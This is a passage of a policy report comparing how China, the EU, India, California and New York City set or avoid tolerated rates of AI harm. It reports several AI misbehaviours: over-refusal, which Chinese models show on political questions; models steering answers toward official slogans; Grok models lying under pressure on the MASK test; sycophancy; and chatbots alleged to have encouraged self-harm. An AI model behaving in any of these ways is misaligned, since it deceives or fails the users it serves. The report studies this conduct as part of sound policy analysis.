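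The CAC also narrowed the ban on "false information" to information that is both false and harmful, so a chatbot's mistake about somebody's birthday is probably no longer illegal. It dropped a vague ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, but added a ban on damaging the national image. The final wording is stricter than the draft on health, reputation and privacy.

The CAC relaxed the duty to prevent false content but kept the duty to prevent subversive content, which suggests that it cared more about political content than about ordinary mistakes. Technical difficulty doesn't fully explain these choices, because a firm can't guarantee that its chatbot will never produce either kind of content.

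It is still unclear how much a firm is responsible for. Sun and Zeng note that the final text borrows the term "producer" from an older regulation about people who create and publish online content. A chatbot company has less control over what appears, because its users write the prompts.

### Limits on training data

The final rules contain no numbers. A technical committee published detailed requirements in February 2024, and the current version is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which are among the firms the standard applies to, helped draft it.

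"GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but firms can't easily ignore this one. They must register a public chatbot with the CAC before launch. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, reports that approval depends on meeting the standard's limits.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, seriously inaccurate answers and useless ones, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice.

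The first limits apply to training data. A firm has to sample each source, such as a website, and may not use the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks. The firm then filters all the data it keeps. After that, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% of those items must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

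Other checks still demand zero. In one, testers draw at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and none may contain personal information that the firm had no consent or other legal basis to use. If a sample of 4,000 is clean, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate at 0.075%, so as many as 750,000 items in a dataset of a billion could still violate the rule. "None" here means none detected in the sample, as it does in tests for Listeria in food.

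CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's "more stringent measures", given "the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration in the Chinese AI industry". As examples of the standard's added detail, it cites procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the firm has permission. Fast updates also complicate testing, because under the standard firms should repeat their safety assessment after every important change to a model.

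### One test, worked through

A firm needs three sets of questions to test a model's answers. The first has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The firm updates all three at least once a month. Testers then draw random samples, and the table shows the result for the smallest samples allowed.

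| Set of questions | Sample | Limit | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks | 100 |
| The model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| The model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The third set limits over-refusal. A chatbot that refused everything would score perfectly on the first two but fail the third, with 300 refusals against a limit of 15. The standard also explicitly requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and to answer all others.

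A model that gives prohibited answers 8% of the time will fail about 80 of the 1,000 questions in the first set. If the results are independent, it has about a 99% chance of staying within the limit of 100, while a model that fails 12% of the time has only about a 3% chance. A thousand questions are therefore enough to distinguish between models with fairly similar failure rates.

The 90% pass mark is an average over all the risks, so a model could fail every question about terrorism and pass the whole test. The first set of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism or extremism, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% if it passed all the others. The second set needs only 20 questions on the subject, or about 12 in a sample of 300, and the limit there is 15 failures. A separate pass mark for each serious risk would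 close this gap, but testers would need many more questions about each one.

### Why 90% is not a harm rate

The test questions are about prohibited subjects, and firms choose many of them to provoke a bad answer. The standard defines a related set, which firms can use to improve their models, as questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". Most people ask a chatbot for help with homework or a recipe, so the pass mark does not mean that one in ten answers from a Chinese chatbot contains prohibited content in ordinary use.

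The invented chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. In this example, only questions like those in the test ever lead to prohibited answers, and the model fails 10% of them, so it barely passes.

| Share of conversations with such a question | Prohibited answers per day | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Both rows have the same test score, but the second chatbot's harm rate is a hundred times as high. To estimate the real rate, a regulator would also need to know what users ask.

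The standard applies the 90% pass mark to a model's original output, before the firm's filters or any other processing. Users may therefore see far fewer prohibited answers than the model produces.

Firms can also prepare for the test. According to CEIAS, they submit the 2,000 questions themselves and most likely write the harmless questions that measure over-refusal. A firm could then stay under the 5% limit by writing easy questions, even if its chatbot refuses harder ones that are just as harmless. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, describes a "cottage industry" of agencies that coach firms to pass. Officials have also put large batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies, according to a 2024 Financial Times report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC,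 part 2*.

Many firms have registered. CEIAS counts 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 services and 46 apps in January and February 2026. Most of those in the CEIAS count registered before the current standard took effect, so these figures don't show how hard the new test is.

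### Filters for the answers that the law still bans

A model can meet the standard with 100 prohibited answers in 1,000, but each of those answers could be illegal if a user received it. Passing does not protect a firm from punishment, so firms have a strong reason to catch the remaining failures before users see them.

One method is a keyword list. The standard calls for at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight political and moral risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Firms must update the list at least weekly, which lets them react to the news. In August 2025, police in the city of Jiangyou beat people protesting the official response to a bullying case. When the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked chatbots about the police there, two refused at once. DeepSeek began to write about the protests, and then the whole answer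 disappeared. Some chatbots still discussed the bullying case when the researchers replaced "Jiangyou" with the similar-sounding Chinese word for soy sauce.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied such filters in five chatbots in March 2025, before the national standard took effect. Three experts on Chinese censorship helped them choose 80 politically sensitive questions, and they asked each question five times in each of three written languages. They also recorded the data each service sent to the user's computer, so they could tell when a filter had removed an answer. The table shows the share of questions a filter blocked at least once.

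| Chatbot | Asked in English | Asked in Simplified Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 74% | 76% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% |

These figures include only blocks by filters outside the model. Doubao may have refused or evaded many of the questions that its filter let through.

Filters on the user's question were much more consistent than filters on the answer. In four of the services, the question filter blocked the same questions on all five tries, including one about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but it did so all five times in only 29 of them. That inconsistency is unsurprising, since the model words its answers differently each time.

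The answer filters also often acted only after DeepSeek and Qwen had sent nearly the whole answer to the user's computer, and then removed it from the screen. They made obvious mistakes too. When the researchers asked who leads China, Qwen correctly named Xi Jinping, and a filter then replaced the answer with a content warning. A firm that fears punishment for a single bad answer has a reason to accept such mistakes, and the test doesn't count them if it covers only the model's original output.

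### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The authorities mostly enforce the rules through campaigns. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, reports that they removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in three months of one campaign. Woo's sources also said the government was wary of overregulating, in case China fell behind the United States in AI.

A larger campaign began in April 2026. Its first phase targeted unregistered models, weak filters, unsafe training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports the CAC's results for that phase, which included action against more than 14,000 AI products and the removal of over 6 million pieces of content. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and the AI company Zhipu built a model to review text and other media. In September, Xinhua's *China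 cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported the removal of 5.61 million items and penalties for more than 49,000 accounts. It also said the operators of four large chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, had tightened their review of training data and output.

These totals are a poor measure of how often the authorities punish a chatbot company for a bad answer, because they include posts by ordinary users, such as videos that imitate public figures, and websites whose AI characters produced sexual material. Neither report describes a penalty for a large registered chatbot over a single answer. The CAC seems to act mainly against firms that skip registration or have poor filters, which is closer to enforcing reasonable care than zero tolerance.

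The absolute bans still matter in serious cases. Merits & Tree's January 2026 issue lists an appeal hearing in what it calls China's first case of an AI provider receiving a criminal sentence over pornographic content.

### When the listed harm is political speech

Many countries restrict some of the 31 risks, such as promoting terrorism and violating privacy. But the list also includes "harming the national image" and undermining "social stability", which can cover ordinary criticism of the government. A critic can fairly object that for these items the test measures how well a chatbot censors political speech, so a high score should not count as safety.

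The effect on political answers is large. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time, while Western models refused at most 3% of the time. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology can't fully explain it.

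A model may favor the Chinese government because of its training data as well as censorship. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature that found that Chinese state media gets into AI training data and can influence answers about China. Fortune also reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

A chatbot can also avoid a refusal by changing the subject. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 places, mostly countries other than China. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Kimi changed the subject in a similar way in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. On the ten worst topics, the four models did this in an average of 24% of their answers in English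 and 59% in Mandarin.

CEIAS reached the models through an outside service and used an AI grader, so users of the official apps might see different results. Two of the models, Qwen and GLM, changed the subject much less often in English, which suggests that the rules don't force firms to train their models to do this. But the test does little to discourage such training. Under the standard, firms should make answers more useful, but it sets no numerical target for usefulness in ordinary chatbots. An answer that recites official slogans isn't a refusal and probably contains none of the 31 risks, so it would count as a success in both the first and third parts of the test.

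## What became of European, Indian and American drafts that asked for perfection?

China kept its ban on prohibited content and added a pass mark that firms could test against. The European Union, India and California also drafted rules that AI firms could not meet, or could not prove they had met. Lawmakers later softened or abandoned most of these demands, usually replacing them with words such as "reasonable" and "feasible". None of the new wording sets a tolerated rate of harm.

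### European data "free of errors"

The EU's AI Act applies many of its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets public benefits. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed that the data used to train and test these systems be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Under a literal reading, a dataset of a million résumés would have violated this requirement if it contained a single wrong date.

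Technology companies complained that no large data set could meet this standard. National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, agreed. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a compromise text, added the words "to the best extent possible" because data sets "can never be completely free of errors". In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring instead that data be "appropriately vetted for errors".

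The final *Article 10* kept the Council's phrase, so data must be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible", considering the system's purpose. The reference to purpose also helps firms, since a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs doesn't need data about pilots.

The new wording contains no number, so a firm still has to guess when its data are clean enough. Suppose it has a million résumés, and 1,000 of them contain an error that could lose somebody a job. Each round of checking costs €500,000 and finds 90% of the remaining errors.

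| Round of checking | Errors left | Cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | €560 |
| Second | 10 | €5,600 |
| Third | 1 | €56,000 |

The 2021 draft would have required a fourth round, and the firm could not have proved that it had finished. The final text lets the firm stop at some point. The firm could argue that one round was the best its budget allowed, and a regulator could reply that a third was obviously possible.

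### How far is "as far as possible"?

The same problem caused a bigger dispute over Article 9, which covers risk management for the whole system. The Commission's proposal required firms to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and to ensure any residual risk was "judged acceptable".

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the first phrase to Europe's rules for medical devices, where it had already caused trouble. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let device makers consider the cost of reducing a risk. The standards body then clarified that in Europe firms had to reduce every risk as far as possible, "without there being room for economic considerations". An industry group for the organizations that certify devices reported that nobody knew "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants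 advised clients to keep considering costs but to put the analysis in a separate document.

The medical device rules now define "as far as possible" in a way that protects a product's usefulness. A surgeon's electric cutting tool would be safer with less power, for example, but the maker doesn't have to weaken it until it no longer cuts. The Commission left this definition out of its AI proposal, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino could not tell why.

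They recommend a reasonableness test based on how likely and how serious a harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the product's usefulness. As a compromise, they suggest the "as low as reasonably practicable" standard, under which a firm may skip a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

These standards can require quite different amounts of checking for the résumé data. If each remaining error costs an applicant €2,000 on average, a simple comparison of costs and benefits would justify only the first round. If "grossly disproportionate" means a cost more than ten times the benefit, the firm would also have to pay for the second round, but not the third. Under "as far as possible", with no regard to cost, it would have to keep checking.

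The Council and Parliament both tried to limit the duty. The Council wanted firms to manage only the risks "most likely to occur". That would have been dangerous, because an unlikely failure can still be a disaster. The final Act leaves those words out. The table compares the Commission's wording with Parliament's amendments and the final text, as the European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces it.

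| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that a firm must identify | "Known and foreseeable" | "Reasonably foreseeable" | "Known and the reasonably foreseeable" |
| Reducing risk through design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Residual risk | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |

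In the last row, Parliament secured the words "technically feasible" but not "reasonably". It also failed to secure a clause requiring firms to weigh precautions against the system's benefits. Legal scholars still disagree about whether a firm may consider cost. A precaution can be technically feasible and extremely expensive, so a strict reader could treat the final phrase as almost the same demand as the original. However, Article 9 now covers only risks that a firm can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by providing technical information. Read literally, that excludes any danger that no firm could reasonably reduce, even a large one.

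The Council also recognized that the Act's requirements can conflict. It gave two examples in its 2022 text. Accuracy can conflict with robustness, and privacy with fairness, since a firm may need sensitive personal data to check its system for bias. Under the final Article 9, firms are to strike "an appropriate balance" between the requirements. A firm can therefore at least admit that it can't satisfy all of them perfectly, as when measures of fairness conflict.

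### Who decides what is "acceptable"?

The Act doesn't define acceptable residual risk. The firm usually judges this first, because most makers of high-risk systems can certify their own products, but a regulator can disagree later.

Article 9 requires a firm to test its system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, a requirement already in the 2021 proposal. But the firm chooses the thresholds. One company could decide that its hiring tool may wrongly reject 2% of qualified applicants, and a competitor could choose 10%, though a regulator might not accept both.

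Many people expected technical standards to settle such questions. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a set for the AI Act. A firm that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Their draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires firms to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". By contrast, CEN's standard for sterile medical devices allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a surviving microbe.

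The difference is reasonable because the AI standard covers exam grading, hiring, medical software and much else, and deals with violations of rights as well as injuries. No single numerical limit would make sense for all of these. CEN and CENELEC could still publish separate limits for particular uses, but the draft leaves each firm to set its own.

The draft also refers firms to the "state of the art", or what experts currently accept as good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that this lets the industry set its own standard. They cite Google's 2023 announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept to keep up with OpenAI. If all the leading firms lower their standards together, what counts as good practice may become less strict too.

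The standards are also late. CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed to speed them up by skipping the final formal vote on a standard if the public consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the German consultation on the risk-management draft as running from September 11 to November 11, 2026.

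The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 didn't supply a measure either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) partly attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delayed standards, and its main remedy is more time. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a nonprofit's copy of the amendments, shows that they postpone the duties for high-risk systems but leave Article 9 and the data-error clause of Article 10 unchanged.

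The amendments also add a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Nobody may sell a system intended for this. A general image generator falls under the ban only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent them. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images. So the EU doesn't require a harm rate of zero from general-purpose tools, even for some of the most widely condemned uses of AI. It didn't specify how large a reduction is sufficient.

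### India's ban on "any bias"

India's technology ministry moved much faster than the EU. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a user that some experts had described policies of Narendra Modi, the prime minister, as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, said the answer broke Indian law. In an advisory on March 1, the ministry told platforms to ensure that their systems "do not permit any bias or discrimination" and do not threaten the integrity of elections.

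The advisory also told firms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. They had to label the models as fallible and report to the ministry within 15 days.

Startup founders and investors objected immediately, mostly to the permission requirement. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". A small company could have waited months for approval while larger competitors with more lawyers got theirs. Chandrasekhar replied that the requirement was meant for large platforms, not startups, but the advisory made no such distinction. Lawyers also questioned whether the ministry could legally create a licensing system by sending a letter.

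On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory. It dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report but kept the labels. It left the sentence about bias almost unchanged, so platforms should still ensure that their systems do not permit "any bias or discrimination".

The ministry dropped its demands that firms apply for permission and send a report, which were annoying but feasible. It kept the demand that they eliminate every kind of bias. Firms can't meet that demand because a system usually can't satisfy all the common measures of fairness at once, and the advisory doesn't specify which to use or allow any tolerance.

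The two remaining duties are also in tension. A platform must prevent all bias and also warn users that an undertested model may be unreliable. A platform that gives this warning is admitting that it may be breaking its duty to prevent bias.

India has since moved away from sweeping controls. Guidelines the government published in November 2025 recommend relying mainly on existing laws for now instead of passing a separate AI law.

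### Chatbots "not foreseeably capable" of harming children

California came closest to enacting an absolute rule with Assembly Bill 1064, which the legislature passed in September 2025. The bill concerned companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship, for instance by remembering past conversations and asking about the user's feelings. It would have barred companies from offering these chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating; having sexual conversations; offering therapy without a professional's supervision; and putting agreement with the child ahead of the facts or the child's safety.

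Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored the bill. The bill's supporters argued that a company should make a product safe before giving it to children, as toy makers have to. The parents of several teenagers had sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots contributed to their children's suicides. Supporters said that in these cases the companies had released products designed to build emotional attachment and left families to discover the dangers.

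Technology trade groups, including TechNet, replied that the wording was vague and would effectively ban chatbots for minors. They feared it would cover general-purpose assistants that students use for homework. Some opponents worried that teenagers would lose a source of support when they had nobody else to talk to.

The opponents were probably right about the wording. A chatbot that encourages self-harm in one conversation out of a million is still capable of it. The word "foreseeably" limits the rule to harms that a company could anticipate, but it doesn't exempt rare ones. By 2025 it was easy to foresee that a language model would occasionally say something terrible. A company that tested its chatbot carefully would have foreseen even more failures, so the rule could have discouraged testing, much as zero tolerance may discourage testing for Listeria.

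The EU's later ban on abusive images also depends on what a firm could foresee, but it exempts general tools with reasonable safeguards. AB 1064 had no such exemption, so a company with excellent safeguards and one known failure in a million conversations could still have violated it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. In his veto message, he supported the bill's goal but warned that such broad restrictions could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He added that young people need to learn to use AI safely and can't do so if the law keeps them away from it.

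On the same day, Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, a milder law that took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for preventing their companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users at risk to crisis services. For users they know to be minors, they must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. The law doesn't specify how often these measures may fail. It also requires chatbots to remind minors to take a break at least every three hours, which is easy to check but protects them much less.

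Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure with stricter rules, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 the two announced a joint version that called for companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and submit to independent safety audits. An auditor can check whether a company has done these things without having to show that its chatbot is incapable of harm.

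### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

California's Senate Bill 1047, from 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It required developers to guard against "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million in damage.

The first version of California's SB 1047 exempted a model from most duties if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had a hazardous capability. This is hard to show, because tests can miss a rare or hidden ability. Later versions required safety procedures that gave "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill specified that this didn't mean full certainty, so it did not demand zero risk.

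Many developers still thought the bill asked too much. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it, as did many developers who release models for anyone to download and modify, because they can't easily give assurances about what a stranger will do with a modified copy. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature changed it to focus more on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes and less on dictating precautions in advance.

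In August 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted many of Anthropic's suggestions. The earlier version had required "reasonable assurance", which concerns how confident a developer can be in the result. The amended bill instead required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard concerns what the developer does, and courts have applied it for generations in cases about car accidents and faulty products. Neither version gave an acceptable probability of disaster. The amendments also limited the state's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

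Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Newsom vetoed it in September. In his veto message, he mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be "equally or even more dangerous", and that it applied regardless of whether a firm used a model in a risky setting. He didn't focus on the duty of care.

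The bill's cost threshold made the rule clearer, but it would also have needed updating. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Since the bill covered only models that exceeded both its computing and cost thresholds, an equally powerful but cheaper model would have escaped it.

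A year later Newsom signed Wiener's Senate Bill 53, which drops the duty of reasonable care and relies on transparency. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must generally report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

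SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't set a maximum probability for such an event. A developer has to describe the thresholds it uses to decide when a model has dangerous capabilities, though it can choose them itself.

### Did softening make the rules workable or empty?

The case for softening Europe's data rule is very strong. Nobody could have complied with the original, so regulators would have had to ignore most violations and choose which firms to punish. Under the final wording, regulators can examine a firm's checks and compare them with those of similar firms. But "the best extent possible" may come to mean whatever the industry finds convenient, particularly if every firm stops after the first round of checking.

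The choice is harder for Article 9. Fraser and Bello y Villarino favor reasonableness, but they acknowledge that a strict rule signals that Europe won't tolerate reckless firms, and that it may stop a company from resolving every doubt in favor of saving money. They reply that firms weigh costs under any rule, and that a law forbidding this encourages them to hide it. The medical-device consultants are good evidence for that. Reasonableness can also be stricter in one respect, because a firm that has done everything feasible still shouldn't sell a product that is too dangerous for the benefit it offers.

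The final Article 9 could work if regulators challenge weak thresholds and publish their decisions, so that other firms learn what "acceptable" means. Without such decisions or more specific standards, a firm could technically comply by choosing a limit its product already meets.

India's revision probably made the advisory emptier. An instruction to permit no bias gives firms no practical help, and an official who dislikes a chatbot's politics can always find some bias to complain about. The revision's defenders could fairly say that an advisory is mainly a signal, and that dropping the permission requirement spared startups a serious burden.

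California's replacements are easier to enforce because they mostly require specific actions. A prosecutor can check whether a company published a safety framework or reported an incident on time. Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* supports this general approach, arguing that narrow requirements such as good documentation and clear accountability can improve safety without hindering innovation much. But a chatbot company can follow its suicide-prevention procedure and still fail to protect a child, and a developer can publish a weak framework and follow it perfectly. SB 53 would expose the weak framework to public criticism but wouldn't require the developer to strengthen it.

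Vague safety laws can become more precise over time, though often only after people die. In 1838 the US Congress required steamboats to carry "suitable" lifeboats and left inspectors to decide what that meant. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was wrecked on the Hudson River with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. About a month later, Congress specified by law how many lifeboats a passenger steamboat had to carry. Enforcement remained poor, and Congress didn't create a central inspection service until 1871.

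## What do AI firms do when a rule gives no threshold?

When a law sets no acceptable rate of harm, AI firms and their customers must still decide what to measure, what to publish and what to sell. Some don't disclose their results, and some set their own limit. Others block a subject, exclude a group of users or write down procedures, and a few make their products measurably safer. Lawsuits and bad publicity often arrived at the same time as a rule, so the rule may not have caused the decisions that followed it.

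### Employers that publish nothing

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, but it sets no passing score. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Employers must publish the results even when every ratio is 1, and a ratio as low as 0.3 does not violate this law.

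In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted the notice for applicants.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. Two employers can use identical software and only one needs an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. According to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, the law's drafters changed its scope late in drafting. The journalism professor Hilke Schellmann called the law "absolutely toothless". An outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".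 Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Some employers probably withheld bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8, the limit in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An employer that doesn't post an audit risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, but publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help somebody win a much more expensive discrimination case.

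*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits published by November 2024, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This share may be so much higher than the 2.3% that Wright and colleagues found (nine ratios out of 386) partly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. Their 13 distinct reports had an average of about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios fall below 0.8, independently of one another, about half of such reports will contain at least one.

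The published ratios are also unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 200 applicants didn't state their race. If all 200 were Black and the tool rejected them all, it selected 450 of 1,200 Black applicants, and the true ratio is 0.75. If it selected them all, the ratio is 1.08. Assuming the missing applicants lowered each ratio as much as possible, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. Assuming they resembled the other applicants, the share was 28%.

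The law allows test data when an employer has too little real data. In a few audits, the auditors used randomly generated scores, which will show little bias even if the tool is biased.

New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. New York State's comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reviewed two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. These figures exclude employers that had published nothing.

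Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city saw no evidence of widespread violations. The city fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to start looking for violations on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt's employer sells the audits that the law requires, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

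Employers weren't publishing audits before Local Law 144, so the law didn't cause most of the nondisclosure, but its loose definition and weak enforcement let it continue. The law seems to have given some employers a reason to hide an audit they had already paid for, much as zero tolerance may discourage food companies from swabbing for Listeria. The evidence that employers hid audits comes mainly from interviews with auditors, and nobody knows how many did.

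### Firms that choose their own number

Several AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are plans for managing the most serious risks from their models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds at which such risks would be "intolerable", but the commitments let each company choose the numbers. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, likewise advise developers to set their own risk-tolerance thresholds and document their reasons.

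Elon Musk's company xAI set unusually concrete limits. In August 2025, it said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK (xAI, 2025). Testers put the model in a situation that rewards lying, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide. They then ask it separately what it believes and check whether the two answers conflict. The 50% limit is generous, although a model that reached it wouldn't necessarily lie in half of its ordinary conversations.

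| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Within xAI's limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% and 46% in its two modes | Barely |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, on a modified version of the test | Yes |

xAI released all four. The figure for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, comes from a critical blog post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, which also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports the Grok 4.1 rates. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the test has 1,000 questions, so a measured rate of 49% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The upper confidence bound is then about 51.6%, which is over the limit. xAI didn't say whether the limit applied to the measured rate or to the bound.

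xAI kept both numbers in a December 2025 version of its framework, which it said complied with California's new transparency law, SB 53. In June 2026, xAI replaced that framework with one that contains neither number. In the new framework, xAI promises to release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", and refers to risk tiers without giving their limits.

SB 53 may have contributed to the change, because it penalizes companies that break their own frameworks, and promising "acceptable" risk is safer than promising a rate below 50%. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one. xAI didn't give this reason, and the new text borrows much of its language from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

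Most companies never gave a number that clear. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores partly reflect the graders' judgment, and they cover what companies wrote rather than what they did. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the low scores.

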